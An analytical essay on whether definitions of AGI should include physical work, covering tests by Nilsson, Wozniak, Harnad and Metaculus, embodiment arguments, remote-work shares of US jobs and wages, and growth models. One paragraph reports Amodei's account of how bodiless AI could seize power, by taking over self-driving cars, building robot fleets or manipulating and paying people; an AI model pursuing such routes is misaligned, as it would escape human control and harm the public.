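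Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, repeats the six properties from the original text almost word for word. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, still uses "powerful AI" and discusses the economic effects of AI that does "most cognitive tasks far better than humans".

The "drop-in remote worker", from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, is a more commercial version of the idea. Todd describes it as an AI you can hire for almost any remote job, including scientific research. "Drop-in" suggests that an employer could give it an account and a manager, like any new colleague, without reorganising the company around it.

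Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets a similar but higher standard for "full AGI". The system has to perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at least as well as top experts and learn new skills. It could therefore do any job that people do mainly by computer or phone.

Definitions based on remote jobs cover slightly different work from definitions based on cognitive tasks. Keeping patient records is a cognitive task, but nursing is not a remote job, so a drop-in remote worker could qualify without being able to keep a nurse's records, which a task-based definition would include. Whether a job is remote also depends on the employer's policy. If a company requires its accountants to work in the office, their jobs are no longer remote, but their tasks are still cognitive.

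### The case for leaving the body out

The case rests on four premises. They support different conclusions, and none of them justifies everything that these definitions leave out.

Hendrycks and colleagues count only cognitive work because, they argue, a mind is distinct from its limbs. That is a good reason to exclude strength, grip and eyesight, since a weak motor is no evidence of a weak intellect. But it doesn't justify excluding physical skill. A surgeon's hands have the same muscles and joints as a first-year student's, and most of the difference between the two people is in their nervous systems. Davidson accordingly counts a plumber's second-to-second decisions as cognitive work.

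Software tools make the boundary between mind and equipment even harder to draw. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI together with its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and users get the whole system anyway. They admit this is awkward, since it is like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. But it is hard to see why a built-in search engine should count as part of the system if a built-in robotic arm does not.

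A physicist who can't move any limb is still generally intelligent, since they can develop theories, supervise students and run a department. People therefore don't need working limbs to be generally intelligent, and it would be odd to require them of machines. This argument is hard to rebut as a point about the word "intelligence".

But the physicist example is a poor guide to what belongs in a test, because the same reasoning would also exclude sight and hearing. A scientist who is blind and deaf is generally intelligent too, yet would lose most of the 10 points that Hendrycks and colleagues give to visual processing and the 10 they give to auditory processing, and so fall well short of 100. Burnell and colleagues partly avoid this problem by noting that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. The example is also irrelevant to whether AI can replace workers, since no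 one would hire the physicist, however intelligent, to fit a boiler.

Cognitive tests are cheaper than physical ones, and their results are easier to interpret. Researchers can put the same questions to a thousand people and to a piece of software under the same conditions, without buying a robot. If a robot drops a plate, they have to find out whether the fault is in the software, the camera or the gripper. These are good reasons to test cognitive abilities first, but they don't show that the untested abilities are unimportant.

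Cognitive tests can also measure the wrong ability. If an AI can search the internet during a history test, the test measures searching rather than memory. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to show how the ten faculties relate to performance in real work, and they consider it essential to test a system on the actual job before anyone relies on it.

*Many of AI's largest effects and risks don't require a body.* An AI that could do all of AI research might speed up its own improvement without one. Todd thinks this could happen before AI can do most other jobs. Amodei thinks the best objection to the fear that AI systems might seize power is that they would have no bodies. He answers that they could take over existing machines such as self-driving cars, speed up robotics research, or build a fleet of robots. They could also manipulate or pay people, who already do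 a great deal on behalf of others they have never met.

This is the strongest practical argument for paying attention to cognitive ability, and it doesn't depend on any theory of the mind. Amodei describes its limits in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, so experiments on them take days or months however clever the experimenter is. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Some of the effects that Todd considers most important, such as AI making its own chips and solar panels, also need machinery. The premise is a good reason to name a cognitive threshold, but it doesn't show that the name should be AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues sensibly name several thresholds separately.

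### Where judgement and movement mix

Definitions that leave out physical tasks work well for translators and bricklayers, but less well for jobs in which a person thinks and moves at the same time.

Driving is a physical task, but the movements are easy, since motors can turn a wheel and press pedals. The hard part is handling situations such as a child behind a parked van, where the driver has to notice the child and guess what the child will do next. Burnell and colleagues use self-driving cars as an example of why AI has to respond quickly as well as correctly. A definition of AGI that excludes driving because it is physical therefore excludes a task whose difficulty is nearly all in perception and judgement.

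Laboratory work raises the separate problem of how to treat delegation. Amodei expects powerful AI to act as a "virtual biologist" that designs and runs experiments, either by controlling laboratory robots or by telling people what to do, as a senior scientist tells graduate students. We say that the senior scientist ran the experiment, but if giving instructions counts as doing the task, an AI can also clean a house by booking a cleaner, and the distinction between cognitive and physical work disappears. Adding the helpers' wages to the AI's costs, as with the engineer who checks a system's code, restores the distinction. An AI that needs a graduate student for every hour of pipetting then counts as replacing only the professor.

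Some of the thinking in surgery is easy to separate from the physical work. Software can read the scans, recommend an operation and plan it. During the operation, the surgeon also learns by touch, and may change the plan because tissue feels harder than it looked. An AI that only advised would need someone to describe that feeling or an instrument to measure it. Deciding what a firm patch of tissue means takes judgement, although definitions that leave out touch treat it as a matter of sensors.

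Nursing is even harder to divide. A nurse who washes a patient may notice a new sore, a wince or a confused answer, and none of these would be in the records if the nurse hadn't been in the room. If an AI takes over the records and a less trained assistant does the washing, together they may do less than the nurse did. *Keep the Future Human* illustrates a cognitive-only definition with a hospital AGI that analyses patient data, suggests diagnoses, designs treatments, manages clinical trials and schedules staff, all at or above the level of top specialists, but doesn't touch patients.

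### Is controlling a robot cognitive work?

Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills from their framework, but one point of their speed score depends on how quickly and accurately a system moves a virtual mouse, for example by drawing as many circles as possible in 20 seconds. This is a small test of motor control. Software controls a robot by sending signals, just as it does when it moves a pointer across a screen, so counting the mouse but not a robot arm on the same computer needs some explanation.

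Amodei's definition has the same gap. It requires powerful AI to be better than the most capable humans at any "remote operations" its interface allows. A person can steer many robots with a keyboard and a video feed, so read literally, the definition requires the AI to beat the best human operator at cleaning a kitchen by teleoperation. But the separate item on robots requires only that the AI "can control" them, and doesn't specify a level of skill. If that item sets the standard for robots, an AI that moves one clumsily across the kitchen would meet the definition.

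The argument against counting robot control as cognitive work is that nearly all physical work would then qualify, so a cognitive-only definition would exclude very little. An estimate of how many dishwashing jobs AI could replace should still treat dishwashing as physical work, even when it is done by remote control, and include the price of the robot.

For measuring intelligence, the better argument is for including physical work. Hendrycks and colleagues leave motor skills out to test the mind and not its actuators. But that aim supports including them, because the fair comparison is between the software and a person who controls the same robot through the same cameras. Both then have the same weak grip and poor eyesight, so any remaining difference is in skill.

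A definition that included this comparison would become more demanding as robots improved. If a human operator couldn't thread a needle with a crude gripper, the software wouldn't have to either, but it would once a better mechanical hand made the task possible for the operator. The restaurant system that breaks glasses would fail only if a cook could put them away safely with the same robot.

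## Definitions that require physical work

Under a definition that includes physical work, the restaurant system fails unless it gets the glasses safely onto the shelf. These definitions vary greatly in how much physical work they require. The easiest requires a system to build a model car once, while the hardest covers every job that people do for a living.

### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". The Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes his proposal, in which AI programs pass if they can "perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans" and researchers measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines do acceptably. The test counts whole jobs, so a machine that only keeps a nurse's records gets no credit for nursing. "Acceptably" sets the standard at roughly the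 level of an employee worth keeping, far below the best expert.

Nilsson gave 22 job titles as examples. By a rough count, a person could do eight of them almost entirely through a computer, including programmer, proofreader and paralegal. Nine require manual work or physical presence, including dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide and security guard. The other five, such as receptionist and retail salesperson, are mixed. A perfect system without a body would pass 36 per cent of the list if the mixed jobs count as failures and 59 per cent if they count as passes. Nilsson didn't choose the titles as a fair sample of the workforce, so these percentages can't be applied to the real economy, but they show how much the result can depend on how the mixed jobs are counted.

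Nilsson later relaxed the test so that machines only need to be able to automate a job, whether or not anyone uses them for it. According to *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one reason was that many of today's jobs will disappear, as making buggy whips did. MIRI proposes choosing a fixed list of important jobs and giving machines a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's licence. This would make the test practical, although Mitchell's warning about the bar exam also applies to driving exams.

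Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult. His reply was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?", since humans do all of those things. But no individual does all of those jobs, even though humanity as a whole does. MIRI offers the better defence that an unusually able person could probably pass nearly all the exams, given a whole lifetime to train for each. Nilsson's own goal was similar. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, quote him as wanting "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. Such a machine would have to learn any job well when taught, but it wouldn't need to start out having mastered them all.

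### Wozniak's coffee test

The coffee test comes from a 2007 interview in which Wozniak doubted that any robot would ever make coffee in a home it had never seen. Adams and colleagues, who include Goertzel and Bach, turned his prediction into a test with rules.

The robot starts at the door of a typical home. It has to ring or knock, explain itself to the householder, come in when invited, find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. The householder has agreed to the test but has no link to the team and no special knowledge of robots. The robot may ask questions, and sometimes has to, but nobody may physically help it. It must also cope with knocking on the wrong door, avoid bumping into pets, and know that a drip pot works without its lid but a percolator doesn't.

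Adams and colleagues' best argument for the test is that it would be very hard to cheat on. A team could load the robot with a database of every coffee maker ever sold, but it couldn't program the movements in advance for every kitchen, cupboard and jar. The only affordable approach would be to build a robot that learns, and such a robot could learn other chores too. Adams and colleagues estimate that a ten-year-old could pass in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice.

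This argument may underestimate engineers. MIRI notes that a researcher in the 1960s might have taken a driverless car as proof of AGI, without foreseeing that Google would first map almost every road in great detail. Wozniak also weakened his case by comparing the robot's search for the kitchen with the many years a person spends learning. A critic at Charcoal Design objected that people find the kitchen in a strange house within seconds. But this objection supports the test itself, because the test measures quick success in a new place.

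### Harnad's robotic Turing test

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad wanted a test of whether a machine has a mind, not whether it could hold a job. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, ranks tests by how much of a person the machine has to match:

- T2 is the usual Turing test, with words in and words out, as between pen pals.
- T3 adds the ability to recognise and handle the things that the words refer to.
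- T4 also requires the machine to match a person's internal workings, down to the molecules in the brain.
- T5 requires it to match a person in every way that anyone could detect.

Harnad considers T3 the right level because people can do far more than exchange words, so a test of whether a machine can do what people do shouldn't be limited to words. Turing hid the players so that their looks wouldn't bias the interrogator, but this also hid much of what people can do. T3 tests those abilities too, and still allows the robot to look like a robot.

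Harnad also has a philosophical reason, based on John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook for shuffling symbols, so he could pass T2 without understanding a word. A robot that picks up the right object is doing more than shuffling symbols, so the thought experiment doesn't apply to it directly. Harnad thinks T4 goes too far because nobody knows which details of the brain matter.

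Harnad intends these tests to last a lifetime. He accepts that no test can prove that something has a mind, so it is unclear why handling cups should be better evidence than talking about them. He can answer that a broader test rules out more machines without minds, though never all of them, because there are fewer ways to build a machine that does everything people do than one that does a fragment of it, such as playing chess.

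### Metaculus's model Ferrari

The forecasting site Metaculus has a question about when the first "general AI" system will be publicly announced. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that mirrors the question, reproduces the criteria. A single software system has to meet all four:

- It reliably passes a two-hour Turing test in which the participants can send text, images and audio files, and the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine.
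- It has general robotic capabilities, so that "when equipped with appropriate actuators" and given instructions that a human could read, it can autonomously and satisfactorily assemble a circa-2021 model of a Ferrari 312 T4 at 1:8 scale, or an equivalent model.
- It answers at least 75 per cent of the questions correctly in every subject of a large question set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and 90 per cent on average.
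- It solves at least 90 per cent of the interview-level programming problems in a test called APPS with its first answer.

The system also has to be "unified", which excludes a bundle of specialised programs. For example, it should be able to explain how it reached an answer or report on its progress while it builds the car. The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system, when its developers confidently and credibly state that it meets the criteria, or when a committee of the question's author and two AI experts decides by majority vote that it does.

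The model car is a clever choice in some ways. The builder has to follow instructions, find small parts and fit them together in the right order, and anyone can see whether the result is a car. The phrase about actuators means that developers can use whatever robot suits the job, so they aren't held back by a clumsy standard gripper and can't blame one for failure. This emphasizes skill, as does the comparison between software and a cook who control the same robot.

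Assembling the car is weak evidence of "general robotic capabilities", though. A single demonstration is enough, even for the Turing test, which the system is supposed to pass "reliably". If a robot completes the car once in 20 attempts on average, a team that makes 50 attempts has a 92 per cent chance of at least one success, even though a robot that failed that often would be too unreliable for a job such as dishwashing. The team can also practise on the same kit for months in its own laboratory, with no limit on time or cost.

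### From one model car to every manual job

These standards fall into a rough order of physical difficulty.

| Standard | Physical work required | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus criteria | Assembling one model car | One success is enough, and the team can choose the robot and practise |
| Coffee test | One chore | An unfamiliar home, with no physical help |
| Robotic Turing test | Whatever an ordinary person can do | A lifetime of normal activity |
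| Full employment test | Every manual occupation | Acceptable work in each |

The gap between the first two rows is larger than it looks, because the coffee test has almost none of the features that make the model car task manageable. The order of the last two rows is debatable. A robot that passed Harnad's test could learn most manual jobs, as an ordinary person can, but perhaps not surgery or diamond cutting. But different machines could in principle pass different parts of the employment test, whereas Harnad's test requires one robot to do everything.

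In 2013, MIRI ranked the "robot college student" test between the coffee and employment tests. In this test, proposed by Goertzel, a machine must enrol at a university and earn a degree in the same way as people. Language models have since made the coursework the easy part. The remaining requirements are mostly physical and depend on the subject. A robot might well earn a mathematics degree before it could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, but a chemistry degree would still require physical work in a laboratory.

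### Karpathy, LeCun and Dettmers

In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early days, told Dwarkesh Patel that people there originally used AGI to mean a system that could do "any economically valuable task" at least as well as a human. People now leave out physical work, which he called "a pretty major concession". His version is stricter than the OpenAI Charter's because it uses "any" instead of "most".

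Karpathy's strongest point is that if people remove the hardest part of a standard but keep its name, they can claim success without achieving what the name used to mean. He still accepts the narrower standard ("we'll take it") because digital work alone is worth trillions of dollars, and he expects the automation of physical work to follow later.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in July 2026 that no robot matches a house cat, or a ten-year-old doing chores. The comparison is effective because neither the cat nor the child is an expert at anything. Both cope with unfamiliar furniture, people and objects after little or no instruction, so a machine that passes professional exams but can't do the same seems to lack something basic. The comparison doesn't show whether robots lack the right software or the right hardware, since a cat also has a superb body. It is also more useful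 as an argument about what AI lacks than as a definition, because nobody would call a machine with only a cat's abilities AGI.

Tim Dettmers, a professor and a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, goes furthest in requiring physical work. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he criticises people in the San Francisco Bay Area for leaving physical tasks and the cost of resources out of their definitions. He argues that true AGI would have to do economically meaningful work in the physical world, which he describes as the largest economic sector. He doubts that this will happen because robots, like language models, need exponentially more resources for each steady gain in ability, and data from the physical world is too expensive to collect. He also argues that factories already have specialised machines that a general robot couldn't beat, and he thinks most of the unsolved problems, such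 as stitching sleeves to T-shirts, aren't worth solving.

Two parts of this case conflict. Under a definition based on economic value, failing at the physical tasks that machines can't yet do matters much only if those tasks are worth a lot, and in that case companies have a strong reason to pay for the data. Dettmers's examples also come mainly from factories and his own home, and leave out most of the manual jobs on Nilsson's list, such as roofing, repairing engines and caring for people who are ill. His argument about the cost of data is more serious and doesn't depend on his other arguments.

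### Does intelligence need a body?

Supporters of definitions that require physical work often conflate three arguments: that intelligence needs a body, that physical work is part of what "general" means, and that physical work is a large part of the economy. Each has its own premises, so someone can accept one and reject the others.

The claim about bodies is the most ambitious. Around 1990 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued for it from evolution. Animals took far longer to develop perception and movement than humans took to develop language and abstract reasoning. If evolutionary time is a guide to difficulty, reasoning should be fairly simple to add to a creature that can already perceive and move, and very hard to build without those abilities. A more recent essay in The Gradient also urges researchers to start with a body and its interaction with the world, instead of combining separate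 systems for text, images and so on.

Harnad's version is about how words get their meaning. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone finds only words that lead to other words. The learner has to connect some words directly to things by seeing and handling them. Harnad estimates that about a thousand such words would be enough to define all the rest. *Peeking Behind the Screen*, written long before modern chatbots, makes the bolder prediction that if the judges were rigorous enough, only something with a human-like body and a human life could pass even the text-only Turing test. The test would then be as useless as a strength test that requires lifting a 25-tonne rock, which would prove a person's strength but which nobody could pass.

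Language models are strong evidence against much of this. GPT-5 got full marks for reading, writing and mathematics in Hendrycks and colleagues' framework without ever having handled a physical object. Brooks's argument would have led us to expect competent robots before competence in mathematics. A suspicious enough judge might still identify a model by asking about bodily experience, but a model can answer many such questions because people have written so much about things like cold floors and stubbed toes.

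Harnad replies that the models cheat. In *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*, a 2026 record of his conversations with chatbots, he compares their training text to crib notes, written by countless people whose own words were connected to the world. This reasonably explains how a system without a body can talk so well about things it has never touched. But it also implies that a system can do the tasks in a task-based definition without a body of its own, if it can borrow what it needs from people with bodies.

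So the success of these models refutes only part of the embodiment argument. The claim that a system needs its own body to become good at cognitive tasks is now very hard to defend for mathematics, programming and writing. But their success doesn't refute the claim that words mean nothing *to* such a system, because that claim isn't about performance. Researchers can also still test Harnad's prediction that a machine can reach human-level robotic ability only from the bottom up, by learning through its senses and movements before it learns from text. In *Vector Grounding?* he allows that a language model that was also an autonomous robot "would have a shot" at meaning. Engineers already build robot controllers on top of models trained on text and images. If a robot with such a controller reached T3, it would count against his view that learning has to start with the body.

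Even if the embodiment argument were correct and no system could master cognitive work without a body, that would be a poor reason to put physical tasks in a definition. Systems without bodies would already fail the cognitive tests, so a physical test would be unnecessary.

### Does "general" include physical work?

A simpler argument is that a general system should handle the whole range of problems that people handle, and many of those are physical. The Gradient's examples are repairing a car, untying a knot and preparing food. On this view, a definition that leaves out physical problems describes a broad but still specialised intelligence.

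The best argument against requiring physical work is that "general" always has an implied range. A general practitioner doesn't perform heart surgery, for example, and in "artificial general intelligence" the word describes intelligence, not every human ability. Some limit is also necessary because people in some countries are paid to donate blood, so a definition that included everything people do for money would exclude any machine that couldn't do that.

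This reply works against the examples of strength and blood, but not against the example of untying knots. A person untying a knot has to see how the rope runs, guess which loop to loosen, and change the plan if the knot tightens. This is problem solving, and it would count as cognitive if the rope were on a screen. So the argument from generality, like the comparison with a human operator, supports including the skill in physical tasks, but it doesn't require the machine to have good hands.

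Another option is to use separate names. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, distinguishes digital from physical AI and uses "physical artificial general intelligence" for the long-term goal of physical AI. This avoids arguing over whether "general" includes physical work, although it would not settle what "AGI" means in contracts or forecasts that already depend on the term.

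### Is the economy mostly physical?

Karpathy and Dettmers both make the economic argument, which doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence. If AGI means outperforming people at economically valuable work, and much of that work is physical, then a system that can't do physical work doesn't qualify as AGI. Someone who defines AGI by mental abilities, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, can reject that definition. They can add that economic value is a bad measure of intelligence, since no one considers an excavator intelligent even though it does the work of many people with shovels.

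The argument is sound if one accepts an economic definition. But unless the threshold is as strict as Karpathy's "any", the argument's strength depends on how much work is physical, and its advocates are guessing at that. Karpathy put work that can be done entirely from home at 10 to 20 per cent of the economy, but said he didn't know the numbers. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded with an AI model's estimate of 30 to 35 per cent for pure knowledge work and 12 to 17 per cent for pure manual work. About half of all work would then mix the two, so whether a system without a body could do "most" work would depend on how much credit it got for doing part of a job.

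## How much human work is physical

Economists and statisticians have better estimates than Karpathy's guess of 10 to 20 per cent, though mostly for the United States. Many of these researchers measure remote work, because it is easier to find out whether people could do a job from home than how much of the job is thinking.

### Counting jobs, tasks and hours

The best-known estimate, from Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman's *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), is that people could do 37 per cent of US jobs entirely from home. Those jobs account for 46 per cent of all wages. Dingel and Neiman used O*NET, a US government database that describes nearly 1,000 occupations. O*NET doesn't record whether people can do a job at home, so they looked for survey answers that ruled it out. They excluded an occupation if, for example, most of its workers were outdoors every day, or if the average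 worker used email less than once a month or dealt with violent people at least once a week.

Dingel and Neiman also applied their classification to 85 other countries and found that a smaller share of jobs could be done from home in poorer ones. The share was more than 40 per cent in Sweden and the United Kingdom, but less than 25 per cent in Mexico and Turkey. The figures for poorer countries may still be too high, because Dingel and Neiman assumed that an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere. A shop manager in a poor country probably spends less time at a computer than one in the United States.

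The method tends to overcount because it includes any job that the survey doesn't rule out. *Consequences of automating remote work*, from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, instead classifies the individual tasks in O*NET. It used the language model GPT-4o to label each task as remote or not, with a small random sample checked by hand. About 34 per cent of tasks were remote, but all five of the most important tasks were remote in only about 13 per cent of occupations. Counting just the top three tasks raised that figure to 18 per cent.

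Part of the gap between the two estimates probably comes from their different purposes. Dingel and Neiman wanted to know which jobs could continue during a pandemic, when doctors saw patients by video and people accepted lower quality, while Epoch AI looked for tasks that software could take over by controlling a computer. Epoch AI's question is more relevant to defining AGI, although its labels depend on how a language model classified short task descriptions.

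The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements Survey* measures the physical side of work more directly, grading US jobs by the strength they require. In 2025, 30.3 per cent were sedentary, 33.7 per cent light, 29.1 per cent medium and 6.2 per cent heavy. The Bureau defines a sedentary job as one in which a worker stands for no more than a third of the day and lifts only things like a pen or a few sheets of paper.

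The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *On average, workers spent 44.9 percent of the workday sitting in 2025* (2026) comes closest to splitting working hours into physical and cognitive work. Workers spent the other 55.1 per cent standing, walking or in low postures such as crouching. Posture is a poor guide to the kind of work, though, since a lorry driver sits to do a physical task and a lecturer stands to do a largely cognitive one. The Bureau also reports that telework was available to 14.7 per cent of workers, but that figure partly reflects employers' policies.

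| Measure for the United States | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Wages earned in jobs that people can do entirely from home | 46% | Dingel and Neiman |
| Working time spent sitting | 44.9% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Jobs that people can do entirely from home | 37% | Dingel and Neiman |
| Tasks that people can do remotely | 34% | Epoch AI |
| Jobs that need only sedentary strength | 30.3% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
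| Occupations whose three most important tasks are all remote | 18% | Epoch AI |
| Workers with telework available | 14.7% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Occupations whose five most important tasks are all remote | 13% | Epoch AI |

Karpathy's guess may have been about right if his phrase "only knowledge work" is read strictly. The occupations that pass Epoch AI's tests account for roughly 16 to 22 per cent of wages, if they are of average size and pay as far above the average as Dingel and Neiman's home-based jobs do. His guess looks far too low next to Dingel and Neiman's 46 per cent, the natural comparison for a share of the economy, but that figure uses a broader definition.

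### Mixed jobs

The estimates differ so much because most occupations mix cognitive and physical tasks. Roofers also send invoices, for example, and office managers also deal with broken printers. Labeling a whole occupation as either cognitive or physical therefore leaves out part of the job.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from the work of 44 occupations, which together earn about $3 trillion a year in the United States. OpenAI chose occupations that were "predominantly digital", meaning that at least 60 per cent of their tasks were digital. They include pharmacists, concierges, supervisors of police officers and registered nurses. Nurses alone earn $323 billion a year, more than a tenth of the total. The test leaves out manual tasks, so a model could get full marks for nursing without being tested on physical care such as washing a patient.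 Full marks would therefore not show that AI could do $3 trillion worth of work.

The 60 per cent is also a share of weighted tasks, not of working time. Patwardhan and colleagues weighted each task by the average of three ratings: its frequency, importance and relevance to the job. Updating a record and turning a patient over in bed could get the same weight even if the first takes one minute and the second takes twenty. If a job's physical tasks are slower, measuring by task makes the job look more digital than measuring by hours would.

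People in the same occupation also do different work. *Work that can be done from home* (Adams-Prassl, Boneva and colleagues, 2021) used large surveys in the United States and the United Kingdom and found that the share of tasks people can do from home varies considerably within occupations as well as between them. One lawyer may draft contracts all week while another is in court every morning. These differences may roughly cancel out in a national total, but they make it risky to estimate from an occupation's name how many of its workers AI could replace.

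### Does remote work add up to "most"?

Suppose an AI system does all remote work better and more cheaply than people but does no physical work. It meets the Charter's standard of "most economically valuable work" only if remote work makes up more than half of the total. In the United States, whether remote work exceeds half depends on the unit of measurement.

Non-physical work makes up clearly less than half of human work when measured by jobs. Even Dingel and Neiman's generous method puts its share at 37 per cent, and the share is smaller in poorer countries. Measured by tasks, the share is 34 per cent. Measured by wages, it is 46 per cent, close enough to half that the result depends on how mixed jobs are treated.

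The 46 per cent excludes remote tasks within the other jobs, which earn the remaining 54 per cent of wages. If just over 7 per cent of the pay in those jobs is for remote tasks such as keeping records and preparing estimates and invoices, the system passes. That seems easy to reach. But jobs that people can do from home in an emergency also include tasks that go better in person, and the pay for those tasks should be subtracted. If in-person tasks account for a tenth of the pay in home-based jobs, the system starts from 41 per cent, and remote tasks have to make up about 16 per cent of the pay in the other jobs. If in-person tasks account for a quarter, the required share rises to 29 per cent.

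So the result measured by wages is too close to call, and settling it would require a careful count of what employers pay for each task. An expert panel judging AGI under OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft could have defended either verdict.

### Why the remaining work limits the gains

The share of work that is physical also affects how much richer AI could make the economy. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Jones (2026) points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desktop computers than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. Computers do some steps very quickly, but people still have to do the others. Jones calls these slower steps "weak links".

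The same thing can happen within a single job. Karpathy told Patel that the number of radiologists was still growing, although computers had become very good at reading images. He said this was because the job includes dealing with patients and much else. Patel suggested that when AI does 99 per cent of a job, the last 1 per cent becomes extremely valuable, so wages might rise until AI can do that part too, and then collapse. Karpathy doubted this was happening in radiology.

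How much a weak link matters depends on how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Here, σ is the percentage by which the ratio of remote to physical work rises when remote work becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to physical work. At σ = 0, the two are used in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, and extra units of one are useless without more of the other.

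When σ is below 1, the Baumol effect shrinks the share of spending that goes to the work AI makes cheap, as happened with farming. When σ is above 1, that share grows, as in Epoch AI's example of British textiles after power looms arrived.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, with one worker on each, and all workers are equally good at every task. AI then takes over 40 tasks and does them for free in any quantity. The 40 displaced workers spread evenly over the other 60 tasks, so each of these now has 100/60, or about 1.67, workers and produces 1.67 times as much. At σ = 0, total output can grow only as much as the output of the scarcest tasks, so it also rises to 1.67 times its original level.

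At σ = 0.5, the free tasks help too, because people can use more of them in place of the scarce ones. Total output is then the harmonic mean of the tasks' outputs, which is the reciprocal of their average reciprocal. Before AI, each task's output is 1, so total output is 1. Afterwards, the free tasks have unlimited output, so their reciprocals are zero, while the other 60 tasks each have a reciprocal of 0.6. The average reciprocal over all 100 tasks is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so total output is 1/0.36, or about 2.8 times its old level.

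For any share $s$ of work that AI takes over, and any σ below 1, the same reasoning gives

$$\frac{Y_{\text{after}}}{Y_{\text{before}}} = \frac{1}{1-s}\times(1-s)^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)} = (1-s)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $Y$ is total output. The first factor, $1/(1-s)$, comes from the workers who move to the remaining tasks. The second comes from the abundance of the free tasks, and equals 1 when σ = 0. In this model output cannot rise any further, because AI's work is already free and unlimited.

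| Share of work that AI takes over | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (the middle of Karpathy's guess) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 34% (remote tasks) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| 40% | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 46% (wages in home-based jobs) | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 11.8 |

The limit rises towards infinity as σ approaches 1, and there is no limit when σ is 1 or more. The value of σ therefore matters even more than the physical share of work.

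The model omits several things that would make the gains smaller. It leaves out capital, so it implies that 1.67 times as many builders put up 1.67 times as many houses, even if they have to share the same cranes. It also assumes that an accountant can work as a competent roofer from the first day. Real AI systems need chips and electricity, so their work is neither free nor unlimited.

The model's largest omission is new technology, which would instead increase the gain. AI that does all remote work would also do a great deal of research. It could invent better tools for the remaining workers, or better robots, which would reduce the share of work that needs people. The formula is best read as an estimate of the gain from cheap desk work alone, while the rest of the economy keeps its current methods.

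### How much growth from cognitive work alone?

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates how much automating all cognitive work would raise GDP. About two thirds of GDP goes to labour. They assume that AI does half of that work, equivalent to a third of GDP, with unlimited productivity. GDP then rises by 18 per cent at their preferred value of σ = 0.3 (their formula gives 19) and by 50 per cent at σ = 0.5. Automating only software, which is about 2 per cent of GDP, would raise GDP by about 2 per cent at σ = 0.5.

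These figures are so low partly because Jones and Tonetti use only the second factor in the formula above, which assumes that workers displaced by AI don't move to other tasks. That is a fair way to isolate the effect of weak links, but a strange forecast for a whole economy. If the displaced workers all took physical jobs and did them as well as existing workers, with no extra machinery, the same equation would give a gain of about 48 per cent at σ = 0.3 and 100 per cent at σ = 0.5.

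Epoch AI's estimates for remote work are much higher. In its cautious scenario, σ is 0.5, remote work starts at 34 per cent of the total, and half of the displaced workers move to other tasks. AI then increases the number of remote workers by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and GDP doubles. Doubling over a decade would mean growth of more than 7 per cent a year. This result is closer to Jones and Tonetti's than it looks. With a remote share of 34 per cent and σ = 0.5, output rises about 1.5 times if no displaced workers move to other tasks, 1.9 times if half do and 2.3 times if all do.

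The disagreement is mostly over Epoch AI's other scenario, which its author considers more likely. In it, σ is 10 and GDP grows more than tenfold, which means growth of more than 25 per cent a year if this happens within a decade. The main evidence for such a high σ comes from the pandemic, when roughly a third of US workers switched to remote work, yet GDP fell by only about 9 per cent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Some of that fall came from people leaving work altogether. A model fitted to these data put σ at 12.9, though the author warns against taking the exact number seriously.

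The pandemic is weak evidence on whether desk work can replace physical work. Most people who went home kept doing the same tasks, so it mainly tested whether meetings work as well by video. Nurses, lorry drivers and warehouse staff kept working in person. To show that desk work can replace physical work, we would need a case in which physical work became scarce and extra desk work made up for it.

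Epoch AI's author acknowledges another explanation, that people could have done much of their work remotely all along, and argues that the conclusion would be the same because AI could then take over more of it. But with σ below 1, a larger share raises the limit on output but doesn't remove it. At σ = 0.5, a tenfold rise in output would require AI to take over about 68 per cent of all work, far more than even Dingel and Neiman's share of wages.

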